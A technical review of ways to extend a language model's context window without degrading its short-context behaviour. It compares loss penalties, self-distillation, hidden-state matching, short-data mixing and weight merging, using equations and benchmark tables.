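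If the first figure falls during training while the third rises, the constraint isn't protecting ordinary short-context behaviour. If the second stays low while the third rises, the protection extends only to similar tasks. The first measurement takes the most computation. At the LongPO paper's training speed, 200 documents of 128K tokens would take about 1.6 hours, but the measurement would take less because the model only has to read them, not train on them.

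The same figures from a short DPO run would help explain the LongPO paper's main ablation. If LongPO has a lower KL than DPO on ordinary short requests, that would confirm that changing the reference on long inputs affects short ones, which the theory does not guarantee.

### Adding a penalty on short prompts

If the third figure rises too far, the bound suggests a remedy, which is to add the missing KL to the loss:

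$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}+\mu\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_0(y\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here, $\mathcal{L}$ is the full LongPO loss, $x$ is a short prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The original model uses its old RoPE base and the policy uses the new one, so the penalty also pushes the policy to undo changes that the new position encoding makes to short answers.

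Putting the original model first in this KL saves a lot of work, because the company can generate the answers once and reuse them throughout training. The reverse order would need new answers from the policy as it changes. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) puts the original first for the same reason. The bound of Luo and colleagues also has the original model first, so the penalty that takes less work is also the one the theory requires.

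Unlike the LongPO loss, this penalty stops pushing once the policy matches the original. Piskorz and colleagues derive the gradient with respect to the score that the model gives each token before turning scores into probabilities. For token $v$ it is simply the difference between the two models' probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(v)-\pi_0(v)$$

The extra computation is small. A LongPO batch of eight 128K sequences has about a million tokens, and 64 short examples of 1,000 tokens each add about 6%. The company should also include some longer prompts, because the Qwen model's clearest published regression was in following chains of variables at 32K. One 30K example per batch adds another 3%. For 20,000 answers of 300 tokens, storing the 60 most likely tokens at each position takes about 3 gigabytes.

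Choosing the prompts is harder, since nobody can list everything that customers rely on. Kumar and colleagues instead penalised changes in the model's predictions on 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens. In place of KL, they used the distance between the average token embeddings predicted by the original model and the one being trained. They run the original model on the sequences once before training, and the penalty then adds about 11% to the time per step. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the worst loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% of the original score. Every existing method they ran on the full set lost at least 36% on at least one benchmark. In one run, their penalty lost 3.5% with random tokens and 14.1% with real examples.

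Real prompts protected the abilities they covered. In one test on new benchmarks, a model trained with real examples kept its ability to read text in images, which the examples covered, but got worse at diagrams, which they didn't. According to the theory in *CFA*, random tokens can't protect abilities close to the new task, where old and new behaviour compete for the same weights. Answering questions about short documents is very close to answering questions about long ones. A mixture seems sensible for context extension, with real prompts for document questions and common requests, and random sequences for abilities that nobody thought to list. In a toy experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that a half-and-half mixture retained old abilities nearly as well as random inputs alone and learned the new task better. They tested mostly image-and-text models under reinforcement learning, so a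 company extending a chat model should run a pilot first.

Rare answers can change a lot even when the average KL is low. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a limit on KL doesn't by itself limit how many times likelier a single answer can become. According to Song and colleagues, if the KL with the policy as the first argument is $\varepsilon$, an answer that the policy gives with probability $p$ could be up to about $e^{\varepsilon/p}$ times as likely as before. With a KL of 1 nat, an answer that the policy gives 5% of the time might have become hundreds of millions of times likelier. Prompts where a rare bad answer would do serious harm therefore need their own tests.

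The best value of $\mu$ depends on the data, so the company could try three or four values on 64K documents and keep the smallest one that holds short-prompt KL under its limit. It needs to measure that KL on prompts the penalty never covered, because the penalty almost guarantees low KL on the prompts it does cover. Leaving a whole category, such as coding requests, out of the penalty gives a stricter test. If KL stays low on that category too, the penalty is probably protecting more than the prompts it covers.

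## Choosing another way to make the short-context model the teacher

LongPO passes on a model's short-context behaviour through stored pairs of answers. Several other methods also use a model's better performance on short inputs to train it, and some need no answer pairs. A company choosing among them needs to know how much each one improves answers to long inputs and what its loss holds fixed. Some methods compare the new model with the original, while others compare the model in training with itself. A model trained the second way can be fully consistent with itself while drifting away from the behaviour customers are used to.

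### Preference training on short inputs, with a penalty across lengths

*SoLoPO*, published at ICLR 2026, does its preference training on short inputs and adds a penalty when the chosen answer scores differently on the short and long inputs. Its theory assumes that extra text never makes it easier to tell the better answer from the worse one:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x_L)\le p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x_S)$$

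This is plausible when the short input contains everything relevant. It fails for the lease with an amendment on its last pages, because only a reader of the whole lease can tell that nine months is the right notice period.

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score that the preference loss gives answer $y$ on input $x$. The gap between the two answers on the long input can be split into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}r(x_L,y_w)-r(x_L,y_l)={}&[r(x_S,y_w)-r(x_S,y_l)]\\&+[r(x_L,y_w)-r(x_S,y_w)]\\&+[r(x_S,y_l)-r(x_L,y_l)]\end{aligned}$$

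The top line is the preference on the short input, and the other two lines are how much each answer's score changes with length. Preference losses are convex, so the loss on the whole gap is at most the average of the losses computed on three times each part. The long-context loss therefore stays low when the short-context preference is strong and the scores change little with length.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With DPO's loss, the bound never falls below $\tfrac{2}{3}\log 2\approx0.46$, even for a model with perfect short-context preferences and identical scores at both lengths. By comparison, a model with no preference has a loss of 0.69. The bound also applies only to preferences on long inputs, so it does not guarantee anything about short-context behaviour.

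The loss that follows from this theory is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(x_S;\,y_w,y_l)+\alpha\,\big|r(x_S,y_w)-r(x_L,y_w)\big|$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty leaves out the rejected answer, which may say only that the passages contain no answer. This version scored higher than one that penalised both answers. It also saves computation, because the model processes the long input once per pair instead of twice. At 9K tokens, it cut DPO's running time by 52%.

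With DPO, the penalty becomes $\beta\,|\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_S)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_L)|$. *SoLoPO* leaves out the reference model's terms because they are constant, but a constant inside an absolute value changes where the minimum lies. Leaving them out makes the penalty close the gap between the two context lengths, as the method requires, rather than preserve the original model's gap.

The model being trained produces both probabilities in the penalty. In the lease example, the correct answer has a log-probability of −20 given the excerpt and −45 given the whole lease. As written, the penalty pushes the long-input log-probability up and the short-input one down equally hard. The penalty would be zero if both reached −32.5, but the correct answer would then be about 270,000 times less likely given the excerpt than before. The preference term resists this only indirectly, because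 it depends on the gap between the two answers. Blocking the gradient through the short-input probability would avoid the problem, because the penalty would then push only on the long-input probability.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ORPO is a preference loss based on the odds of an answer, $p/(1-p)$, and has no reference model.

| Training | RULER questions | LongBench v2 | IFEval | MATH | Five short tests |
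|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 44.0 | 29.3 | 74.22 | 36.86 | 48.56 |
| DPO on long pairs | 62.2 | 29.7 | 75.30 | 37.99 | 49.01 |
| SoLoPO with DPO | 62.8 | 35.2 | 73.98 | 35.57 | 48.12 |
| ORPO on long pairs | 55.1 | 26.6 | 73.61 | 37.16 | 48.58 |
| SoLoPO with ORPO | 65.1 | 33.2 | 75.18 | 37.16 | 48.77 |

The rise in IFEval from 74.22 to 75.18 with ORPO is well within the noise of a 541-prompt test. The fall in MATH from 36.86 to 35.57 with DPO and the penalty deserves more attention, because ordinary DPO on the short pairs raised MATH to 39.12, about 3.6 points higher. One would expect this gap if the penalty pulls down short-context answers, though it comes from only one run.

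The paper's scores on the original LongBench are less reliable. The paper chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on that same test, and it lists identical scores for SFT and the two ORPO baselines in every column, which looks like a copying error.

The main limitation for context extension is that training used only sequences that fit in the old window, so the short-context results leave out much of the damage that extension can do.

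### Scoring every token against the short-context model

Zhang and colleagues removed the answer pairs altogether. In OPSDL, their method from April 2026, the model reads the whole document and writes an answer. A teacher, the same model given only the excerpt, then scores each token of that answer:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_L,\,y_{<t})}$$

The model becomes more likely to produce tokens with a positive score and less likely to produce those with a negative one:

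$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_L)}\Big[\sum_t A_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_L,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Suppose that the model, reading the whole lease, writes one of these tokens:

| Token | Probability from the excerpt | Probability from the whole lease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fee" | 0.6 | 0.2 | $\log 3=+1.10$ |
| "not" | 0.05 | 0.4 | $\log 0.125=-2.08$ |

The score, averaged over the tokens the model might write at a given point, is minus the KL divergence of the model from its teacher. OPSDL therefore trains directly on a version of the short-to-long constraint, using the model's own answers. LongPO's loss never computes that divergence. OPSDL also stops changing the model once the two distributions match, whereas LongPO keeps changing it at half strength.

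However, a score for one sampled token gives limited guidance. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that lowering the sampled token's logit raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. If the student gives "not" 0.40, "no" 0.59 and "fee" 0.01, lowering "not" raises the logit of "no" 59 times as much as that of "fee", even if the teacher strongly prefers "fee". Comparing the student's and teacher's distributions over the whole vocabulary avoids this. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that minimising KL(teacher ‖ student) raises the teacher's preferred tokens whether or not the student already gives them any probability. With KL(student ‖ teacher), which OPSDL uses, the student can settle on whichever of the teacher's preferred answers it already gives, which disturbs its earlier behaviour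 less.

On RULER at 128K tokens, OPSDL beat both SFT and LongPO:

| Qwen2.5 model | Original | Long SFT | LongPO | OPSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.14 | 63.78 | 61.28 | 73.84 |
| 14B | 46.69 | 73.69 | Did not converge | 80.94 |
| 32B | 54.02 | 80.70 | Did not converge | 84.31 |

The 7B model's score on LongBench v2 rose from 26.2 to 32.6. Its RULER average over all lengths was 86.32, so the mean of the two benchmarks is 59.46, not the 56.61 printed in the paper. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which Qwen's developers trained for long inputs, still did better on RULER at 128K, scoring 81.84.

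The short-context results are less impressive. The 7B model lost an average of 1.3 points across MMLU, ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande, while LongPO lost 1.1 in the same table. It also scored below LongPO on all four benchmarks. Its 1.2-point loss on MMLU is about twice the smallest change the test can reliably detect if 7% of answers flip. Its RULER score at 32K, which is within the original window, fell from 89.2 to 87.1.

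OPSDL's data cost little to prepare, but writing new answers from full documents throughout training is expensive.

### Whether the teacher stays fixed

Zhang and colleagues describe OPSDL's teacher inconsistently. They write that the teacher uses the same weights as the student and "co-evolves" with it, but their algorithm takes a separate teacher model as input and never updates it.

The difference matters a great deal for short-context behaviour. If the teacher is the original model, the loss pulls long answers towards the original's short ones. If the teacher changes with the student, the quantity to reduce is

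$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x_L)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x_S)\big]$$

which is zero for any model that answers the same way at both lengths. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would satisfy it perfectly. The reported loss of 1.3 points can't tell us which version Zhang and colleagues ran.

Some evidence from a related method favours a frozen teacher. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to imitate how it responds when shown a solution that many of its own attempts agree on. This worked with a frozen teacher, but when the teacher shared the student's current weights, the variety of the model's outputs and the training loss both fell to zero within a few steps.

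Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested intermediate choices with SDPO, in which the teacher is the same model given extra help, such as a correct solution or feedback. After each training step, they moved the teacher's weights a fraction of the way towards the student's. The table gives results after training on mathematics. The average also covers two mathematics tests, a logic test and a corrected version of MMLU.

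| Teacher | Average of five tests | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.43 | 62.94 |
| Frozen | 71.88 | 58.72 |
| Moves 5% towards the student at every step | 65.34 | 55.87 |
| Fixed for ten steps, then replaced by the student | 72.94 | 60.86 |

Updating the teacher continuously did badly at 5% per step, but at 1% per step it gave better overall results than a frozen teacher. Replacing the teacher every ten steps also did slightly better than freezing it, even on GPQA. But replacing it removes the only link to the original model, and the advantage may not last through a much longer run.

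A frozen teacher didn't prevent forgetting either. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, the model with a frozen teacher finished with 9.93% on tool use, down from 48.90% before any training. The model whose teacher moved 5% at each step fell to nearly zero after the third subject. The model trained with GRPO, which rewards whole answers, finished above the original model in every category. A company that extends a model's context window in several rounds takes a similar risk and should repeat the short-context tests after each round.

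Unusually, the largest losses were on tasks moderately similar to the training data, while tasks that were very similar or very different mostly improved. For a model trained on questions about long documents, the moderately similar tasks might include summarising a short report or editing a pasted email, so it is worth running separate regression tests on them.

Wang and colleagues also prove why learning from a better-informed teacher can move a model further than necessary. Let $P_0$ be the original model's distribution over answers, and $P_B$ the distribution that the teacher's guidance leads to. Of all the distributions that succeed as often as $P_B$, let $Q$ be the one closest to $P_0$. Then

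$$\mathrm{KL}(P_B\,\|\,P_0)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\mathrm{KL}(P_B\,\|\,Q)\ge0$$

Suppose the original model gives a correct answer in either of two wordings, each 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The closest model to the original with 80% success gives each wording 40% of the time, at a KL of about 0.33 nats. A teacher that always uses the first wording leads to the same success rate at about 0.89 nats. The difference, about 0.55 nats before rounding, comes entirely from the change in style.

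The result applies less directly to OPSDL, because its teacher has the original model's short-context style, which the company wants to keep, and $P_0$ on a 110K-token lease is poor behaviour not worth preserving. The result still shows why training on the model's own answers doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

For context extension, a frozen teacher is the better default because it at least ties the target to the old model. It doesn't need a second copy of the weights. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) updates only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, so switching the adapter off recovers the frozen teacher. In an extension run, the teacher should also keep the old RoPE base. Another option is to add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *SimpleOPD* (2026) did this while training a model on long reasoning. The penalty kept answers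 from growing so long that they were cut off, and the score on a test of mathematical proofs rose from 21.7 to 38.5.

### Asking the model to agree with itself

Some methods compare the model with itself by design. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, a paper from the ICML conference, start from the idea that a little more or less earlier text should rarely change a prediction much. They take two overlapping windows from the same text and compare the next-token predictions $p$ and $q$ wherever the windows overlap. Their *long-short misalignment* is a symmetric cross-entropy:

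$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{misalign}}=-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$$

They add this term, multiplied by a coefficient, to the ordinary next-token loss. On Llama2-7B trained with 4K-token windows, a coefficient of 0.1 raised the score on LongBench-E, a set of tasks averaging 5K to 32K tokens, from 24.7 to 26.6. A coefficient of 1.0 lowered the score to 19.9 and more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

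The form of the loss may explain part of that damage. A symmetric cross-entropy is the sum of the two KL divergences and the entropies of both predictions, so it also rewards confident predictions. If both windows give two words a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is 1.39. If both give 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.65. The two windows agree completely in both cases, so a KL divergence would be zero.

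The method also works only when the two windows have similar lengths. In runs with 8K-token windows, allowing much larger differences in length lowered the LongBench-E score from 25.8 to 19.1. In ordinary text, a much shorter window often lacks information that the longer one contains, and training the model to make the same predictions from both teaches it to ignore that information. OPSDL can compare a short excerpt with a whole document because the question comes from the excerpt.

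Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffle the Context*, keep the text the same and change only the position numbers. They pick a random point in a long document and add a random amount to the position of every later token, which makes earlier text look further away. The model then learns to make the same predictions as it does with normal positions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\mathrm{KL}\big[p_{\text{shifted}}\,\|\,p_{\text{normal}}\big]$$

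Gradients from the KL term flow only through the shifted version. When Li and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8K to 64K, the method scored 69.3 on RULER at 64K, compared with 57.3 for ordinary long-context training. Ordinary next-token training on the shifted text scored 67.5, so most of the gain came from training on shifted positions.

Neither loss uses the original model. Li and colleagues report short-context scores comparable to the baseline's, but their baseline was also trained on long text. If ordinary training on long text lowers those scores by four points, a method that matches the baseline lowers them by four points too.

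### Matching the original model's hidden states

Dong and colleagues keep the original model as the teacher and train directly on short text. Their method, LongReD, follows from their diagnosis that extension disturbs the model's hidden states. It adds three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{long}}+\alpha_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{short}}+\alpha_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{short-to-long}}$$

Long-text training is the ordinary next-token loss on documents of the new length $T_l$:

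$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{long}}=-\frac{1}{T_l}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Short-text distillation feeds the same 1K-token text to both models and rewards similar hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{short}}=-\sum_{l\in M}\mathrm{Sim}_l(\pi_\theta,\pi_0)$$

$\mathrm{Sim}_l$ is the average cosine similarity at layer $l$. The set $M$ contains a few layers, mainly those whose attention the extension changed most, and includes the last layer.

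Short-to-long distillation imitates length by skipping positions. Suppose the old window has 8,192 tokens and the new one 32,768. The first thousand tokens of an 8,192-token text might keep positions 0 to 999, while the last thousand get 31,768 to 32,767 and the middle block goes somewhere between. The original model reads the text with normal positions, the new model reads it with skipped ones, and the loss compares their last layers:

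$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{short-to-long}}=-\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{last}}\big(\pi_\theta\text{ with skipped positions},\;\pi_0\text{ with normal positions}\big)$$

In this part of its training, the model thus learns to handle large distances without reading a long document. LongReD has two versions, which place the middle block differently, and the table gives whichever did better on short text. All runs used a billion tokens.

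| Model and new window | Short average, original | Short average, plain long training | Short average, LongReD | RULER, plain | RULER, LongReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 32K | 55.16 | 51.00 | 54.85 | 82.80 | 84.98 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128K | 55.16 | 50.14 | 54.03 | 69.70 | 64.93 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 128K | 51.09 | 40.68 | 47.69 | 44.63 | 53.60 |

At 32K, LongReD recovered nearly all of the short-context loss and did better on long inputs. It preserved code performance especially well, scoring 39.9, compared with 41.2 for the original model and 29.3 for plain training. The 128K results are more mixed. Llama lost almost five points on RULER, although the other version of LongReD lost only 1.3 there and did almost as well on short text. Mistral still lost 3.4 points on short text.

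The ablations give some evidence on whether a constraint on long inputs can protect behaviour on short ones. Without short-text distillation, the short-context scores in Dong and colleagues' table average 54.3, which is only 0.6 below the full method and well above the 51.0 from plain training, though they describe the drop as significant. The model in that ablation never trained on short text with normal positions, so its skipped-position training seems to have protected its short-context behaviour. But the teacher and student read the same ordinary 8K text, which made the transfer much easier than from a whole lease to a polite email.

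Protecting longer inputs within the old window may be harder. When Dong and colleagues increased the text length for short-text distillation from 1K to 8K, the RULER score fell from 85.0 to 75.5. They suggest that matching hidden states over longer texts disturbs the position information in those states. A company that wants to protect prompts of up to 32K would need to test this trade-off.

Dong and colleagues trained only base models on plain text. To protect a chat model, the company should include customer-style conversations and the original model's answers in the short texts. Matching hidden states on web pages may do little to preserve the model's tendency to ask for clarification.

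### Borrowing a stronger teacher

A short-context teacher can't help much with questions that need evidence from the whole document. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) combines rewards for whole answers with token-by-token guidance from a teacher. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) reverses OPSDL by giving the teacher more text than the student, adding feedback that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote on an earlier attempt. This limits the length of the student's answer, because the teacher's context window must hold both the longer prompt and that answer.

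*Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (August 2026) uses a larger model that reads the full input as the teacher, and finds that its token-by-token preferences become less reliable as inputs grow. For each question, the student wrote eight answers and a program graded them. In a task that required collecting data from several tables, the teacher ranked pairs of answers in the opposite order to the program 40.6% of the time on inputs under 8K tokens. Between 32K and 64K tokens, this rose to 64.0%, which is worse than chance.

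*Group-calibrated distillation* corrects for this. It converts the program's grades and the teacher's average scores to a common scale within each group of eight answers, giving $\tilde R$ and $\tilde s$, then adjusts each token's score by the difference:

$$A'_t=A_t+0.1\,c_t\,(\tilde R-\tilde s)$$

The weight $c_t$ lies between 0 and 2 and is larger for tokens that the teacher rated relatively highly. If the program puts an answer one standard deviation above the group's average and the teacher puts it half a standard deviation below, a token with $c_t=1$ gains 0.15. Qwen3-8B averaged 35.1 on five long-context benchmarks before training, 43.6 after ordinary distillation and 44.7 with the correction, so most of the gain came from the larger teacher. The main results don't include short tasks.

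A larger teacher is also a problem for a company that has promised unchanged answers, because the student may copy the teacher's tone, format and decisions about what to refuse, along with its skill at reading long documents.

### Matching the method to the promise

LongReD fits this company's promise most closely because it compares the new model with the original on short text. The company could add OPSDL with a frozen teacher to improve answers about long documents. Nobody has tested that combination, so a pilot should also run each method alone. SoLoPO makes more sense if the model already has a large enough window and the company has questions with known answers.

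If even a small regression is unacceptable, *TransMem* (2026) is another option. It also uses a teacher that sees only the relevant evidence, but it freezes the original weights and trains an added memory module. A developer could bypass the module for short inputs and run the original model unchanged. The model's behaviour could still shift when a conversation outgrew the old window.

The table compares the methods, with LongPO for reference. The score changes come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

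| Method | Training signal | Data needed | What the loss holds fixed | Measured short-context change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongPO | Prefers the stored answer from the excerpt to the one from the whole document | Long documents | The original model's probabilities, given the excerpt | −0.6 to −1.1 points on Qwen 7B |
| SoLoPO | Preferences on short inputs, and equal scores at both lengths | Questions with known answers and supporting passages | The original model on short inputs with DPO; no reference model with SimPO or ORPO | −0.4 to +0.4 points, within the old window |
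| OPSDL | Token probabilities from the excerpt | Long documents, excerpts and questions; new answers during training | The original model only if the teacher is frozen, which the paper leaves unclear | −1.3 points on Qwen 7B |
| LongReD | Hidden states of the original model | Long and short plain text | The original model's hidden states on short text | −0.3 points on Llama at 32K; −3.4 on Mistral at 128K |
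| Long-short misalignment | Agreement between overlapping windows | Plain text | No link to the original model | No comparison with the original in the main results |
| Shifted-position distillation | Agreement between normal and shifted positions | Long plain text | No link to the original model | Similar to plain long training |
| Group-calibrated distillation | A larger model's token probabilities, corrected by a grading program | Long tasks with checkable answers | No link to the original model | No short tasks in the main results |

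## Mixing in short data, merging weights and ordering the training stages

LongPO, LongReD and the other methods described so far all change the loss. Several developers of large open models instead keep the ordinary next-token loss during context extension. To protect short-context behaviour, they mix short sequences into the training data, average the old weights with the new ones, or extend the model before aligning it. None of these techniques needs answer pairs or a second model in memory. Mixing does need text like the original training data, which the model's developer has but a company that downloaded the model usually lacks.

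### Short texts and short sequences

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes extending the context window of a 30-billion-parameter model with 121 billion tokens of further training. Pretraining data made up 79% of the mixture, and nearly all the rest was questions about long documents. The developers first trained only on 512K-token sequences, and scores on short benchmarks fell slightly. Mixing in 4K-token sequences raised those scores again, especially on code and MMLU-Pro, as well as the long-context scores. The paper gives no figures for either change.

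The first attempt probably used the same mixture. If so, most of its text was already of the original kind, but it lacked short sequences. Developers fill a 512K sequence by joining many documents end to end, so a two-page text may begin after 300,000 tokens of unrelated material, whereas a customer's question usually has almost nothing before it.

The Nemotron 3 models have no position encoding, so new position angles can't explain the small loss. The models use mostly Mamba layers, which process the text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary, with a few attention layers in between. The loss therefore seems to come from the training data alone.

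NVIDIA trained the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 34 billion tokens of 1M-token sequences and saw a minor drop in mathematics. It then added 17 billion tokens that alternated between 1M and 4K sequences. For a later 550-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA included 4K sequences from the start, in 8% of the iterations, or about 2.6 billion of the phase's 33 billion tokens. Each iteration had about 25 million tokens, enough for 24 sequences of 1M or 6,144 of 4K. Only the 4K iterations contained instruction-style mathematics and code, because this best preserved short-context scores while reaching high scores on RULER.

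Short sequences also take less computation per token. When Dong and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B to a 128K context on eight GPUs, training on long text alone took 42.8 hours. Replacing half of the tokens with 1K and 8K texts cut that to 30.4 hours.

### A second stage to repair the losses

Instella-MoE lost far more than the Nemotron models. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which passes each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, its developers extended the window from 4K to 64K with about 194 billion tokens, mostly to teach the model to use long documents. They then trained it on another 20 billion tokens of mathematics, code and reasoning to recover what it had lost in the first stage. HumanEval+ in the table is HumanEval with stricter checks, and HELMET is a set of long-context tasks that includes answering questions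 from retrieved passages and whole books.

| Test | Before extension | After the long-document stage | After the recovery stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.1 | 62.8 | 81.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 59.9 | 55.0 | 65.7 |
| Average of ten other short tests | 83.4 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| RULER, 8K to 64K | – | 83.9 | 79.4 |
| HELMET, 8K to 64K | – | 43.7 | 41.5 |

The recovery stage raised mathematics and code scores above their starting levels, but the average of the other ten tests didn't recover at all. MMLU, one of the ten, fell from 70.9 to 68.9 and then to 67.8. GSM8K is also a generous measure of the mathematics gain, because the recovery data included synthetic problems written in its style.

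The developers compared four recovery mixtures. A broad mixture raised GSM8K only to 64.5. A mixture weighted towards mathematics raised it to 80.5 but left HumanEval+ at 57.6, still below its starting point. The two mixtures weighted towards both mathematics and code recovered both scores. A company that relies on a recovery stage therefore has to know in advance which abilities its customers use and find data for each.

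Instella's developers put all of the recovery text in 64K sequences, but they used *document masking*, which stops attention from crossing between documents and restarts the position numbers at each new one. The model then processes a short text as if it were alone, much as it would in a separate 4K sequence, so the approach seems consistent with the lesson from Nemotron. The first stage also used masking, and GSM8K still fell by 14 points. The cause was probably the subject matter of the text, since adding mathematics fixed the problem.

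The recovery stage lowered long-context scores most at the full 64K length, where RULER fell from 76.4 to 70.8 and HELMET from 41.0 to 36.2. These are large losses for a stage that follows 194 billion tokens of long-context training.

### Extending with little or no short data

The opposite policy did well in *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, where researchers extended a seven-billion-parameter model from 32K to 128K by training it on questions about long documents. They kept the total at 5 billion tokens and varied how much of it was short:

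| Share of short data | Short-task average | Long-document average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.47 | 50.59 |
| 0% | 65.48 | 57.70 |
| 20% | 66.53 | 55.57 |
| 40% | 66.14 | 57.01 |

They chose to use no short data, and suggest a 40% share for anyone who needs to protect short tasks more strictly. The evidence that short data harms long-document accuracy is weaker than it looks. If the harm came from short data taking up part of the training budget, a 40% share should have lowered accuracy more than a 20% share, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points at 40% and 2.1 points at 20%. Some of that difference is probably noise between training runs. A company could also add short data on top of the long data. This would take some extra computation but wouldn't reduce the amount of long data.

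Scores on individual short tasks changed more than their average did. With no short data, the score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, fell from 53.0 to 49.3, but a gain of about four points on questions about everyday photographs nearly cancelled that loss. With 20% short data, the MMMU score was 54.3. A company with a separate limit for each ability might well reject the model trained without short data, even though its average fell by only a point.

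Variety in length also helped on long documents. The researchers compared two sets of training data, one with 84% of its examples above 100K tokens and one with 24%. The second, more varied set scored 1.3 and 1.7 points higher on two of the three kinds of question and about the same on the third. This agrees with NVIDIA's finding that 4K sequences raised long-context scores.

Better long data may reduce the need for short data. In *PolicyLong*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended Qwen2.5-3B from 32K to 128K on long sequences assembled from related short documents. They found places where the model was unsure of the next word and added other documents that made it more certain. When the original model chose all the documents beforehand, the average RULER score at 8K to 32K fell from 81.8 to 80.5. When the model in training chose them again for each of four stages, the average was 82.1.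 RULER covers only a narrow part of short-context behaviour, so these scores are little evidence of the effect on mathematics or chat.

### Averaging weights and training only attention

*Merging* combines two models with the same architecture by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_{\text{ext}}$ are the extended weights, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single model of the same size as the original, and merging the weights requires no further training.

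A rough calculation suggests why the halfway point might be a good compromise. For small changes $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$ in the weights, the KL divergence from the original model is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the model's outputs respond to movement in each direction. Halving $\Delta$ divides this by four. If the loss on long inputs is also roughly bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at the extended model, the halfway point keeps about three-quarters of the improvement. So the company would give up a quarter of the gain to remove three-quarters of the drift.

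The calculation leaves out the position encoding. A merged model has to use one RoPE base, and it needs the new one to read long inputs. Averaging the weights doesn't undo the change in rotation angles, and half of the average comes from weights that were never trained with the new angles.

The other shortcut is to update only the attention layers during extension. Raising the RoPE base directly changes only the attention computation, and the feed-forward layers hold much of what the model knows, so freezing them should protect that knowledge. Dong and colleagues tested both shortcuts on Llama-3-8B with a 32K window:

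| Training | Average of five groups of short tests | Code | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.2 | 41.2 | – |
| All weights | 51.0 | 29.3 | 82.8 |
| All weights, then averaged with the original | 53.5 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Attention layers only | 53.8 | 39.2 | 85.9 |
| LongReD | 54.9 | 39.9 | 85.0 |

Averaging removed about 60% of the short-context loss, and training only attention removed about 70%. Neither did worse on RULER than ordinary training, and the attention-only model had the best RULER score. LongReD did better on most short tests, as Dong and colleagues emphasise, but averaging and attention-only training are much simpler and come close. The table covers only one base model, extended to four times its original window, so it would be worth repeating the comparison on a chat model before relying on it.

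Attention-only training may make a model easier to mislead. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that misleading background hurt models more after attention-only updates than after feed-forward-only ones, so the company should include some short prompts with false statements in its tests.

Developers also merge models for reasons unrelated to context length. Before extending Instella-MoE, its developers averaged the weights of three versions trained on slightly different data. The merged model scored an average of 80.9 on twelve tests, compared with 79.7 for the best single version. The three versions shared a position encoding and started from the same checkpoint, so they were easier to merge than models from before and after an extension.

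### Extending before or after alignment

Instella's and Nemotron's developers extended the base model and then aligned it. Extension can't damage aligned behaviour in that order, because the model doesn't have any yet. The alignment data can also be mostly short. Instella has a 64K window, but its supervised fine-tuning used examples of at most 32K tokens, and its preference training and reinforcement learning used 16K.

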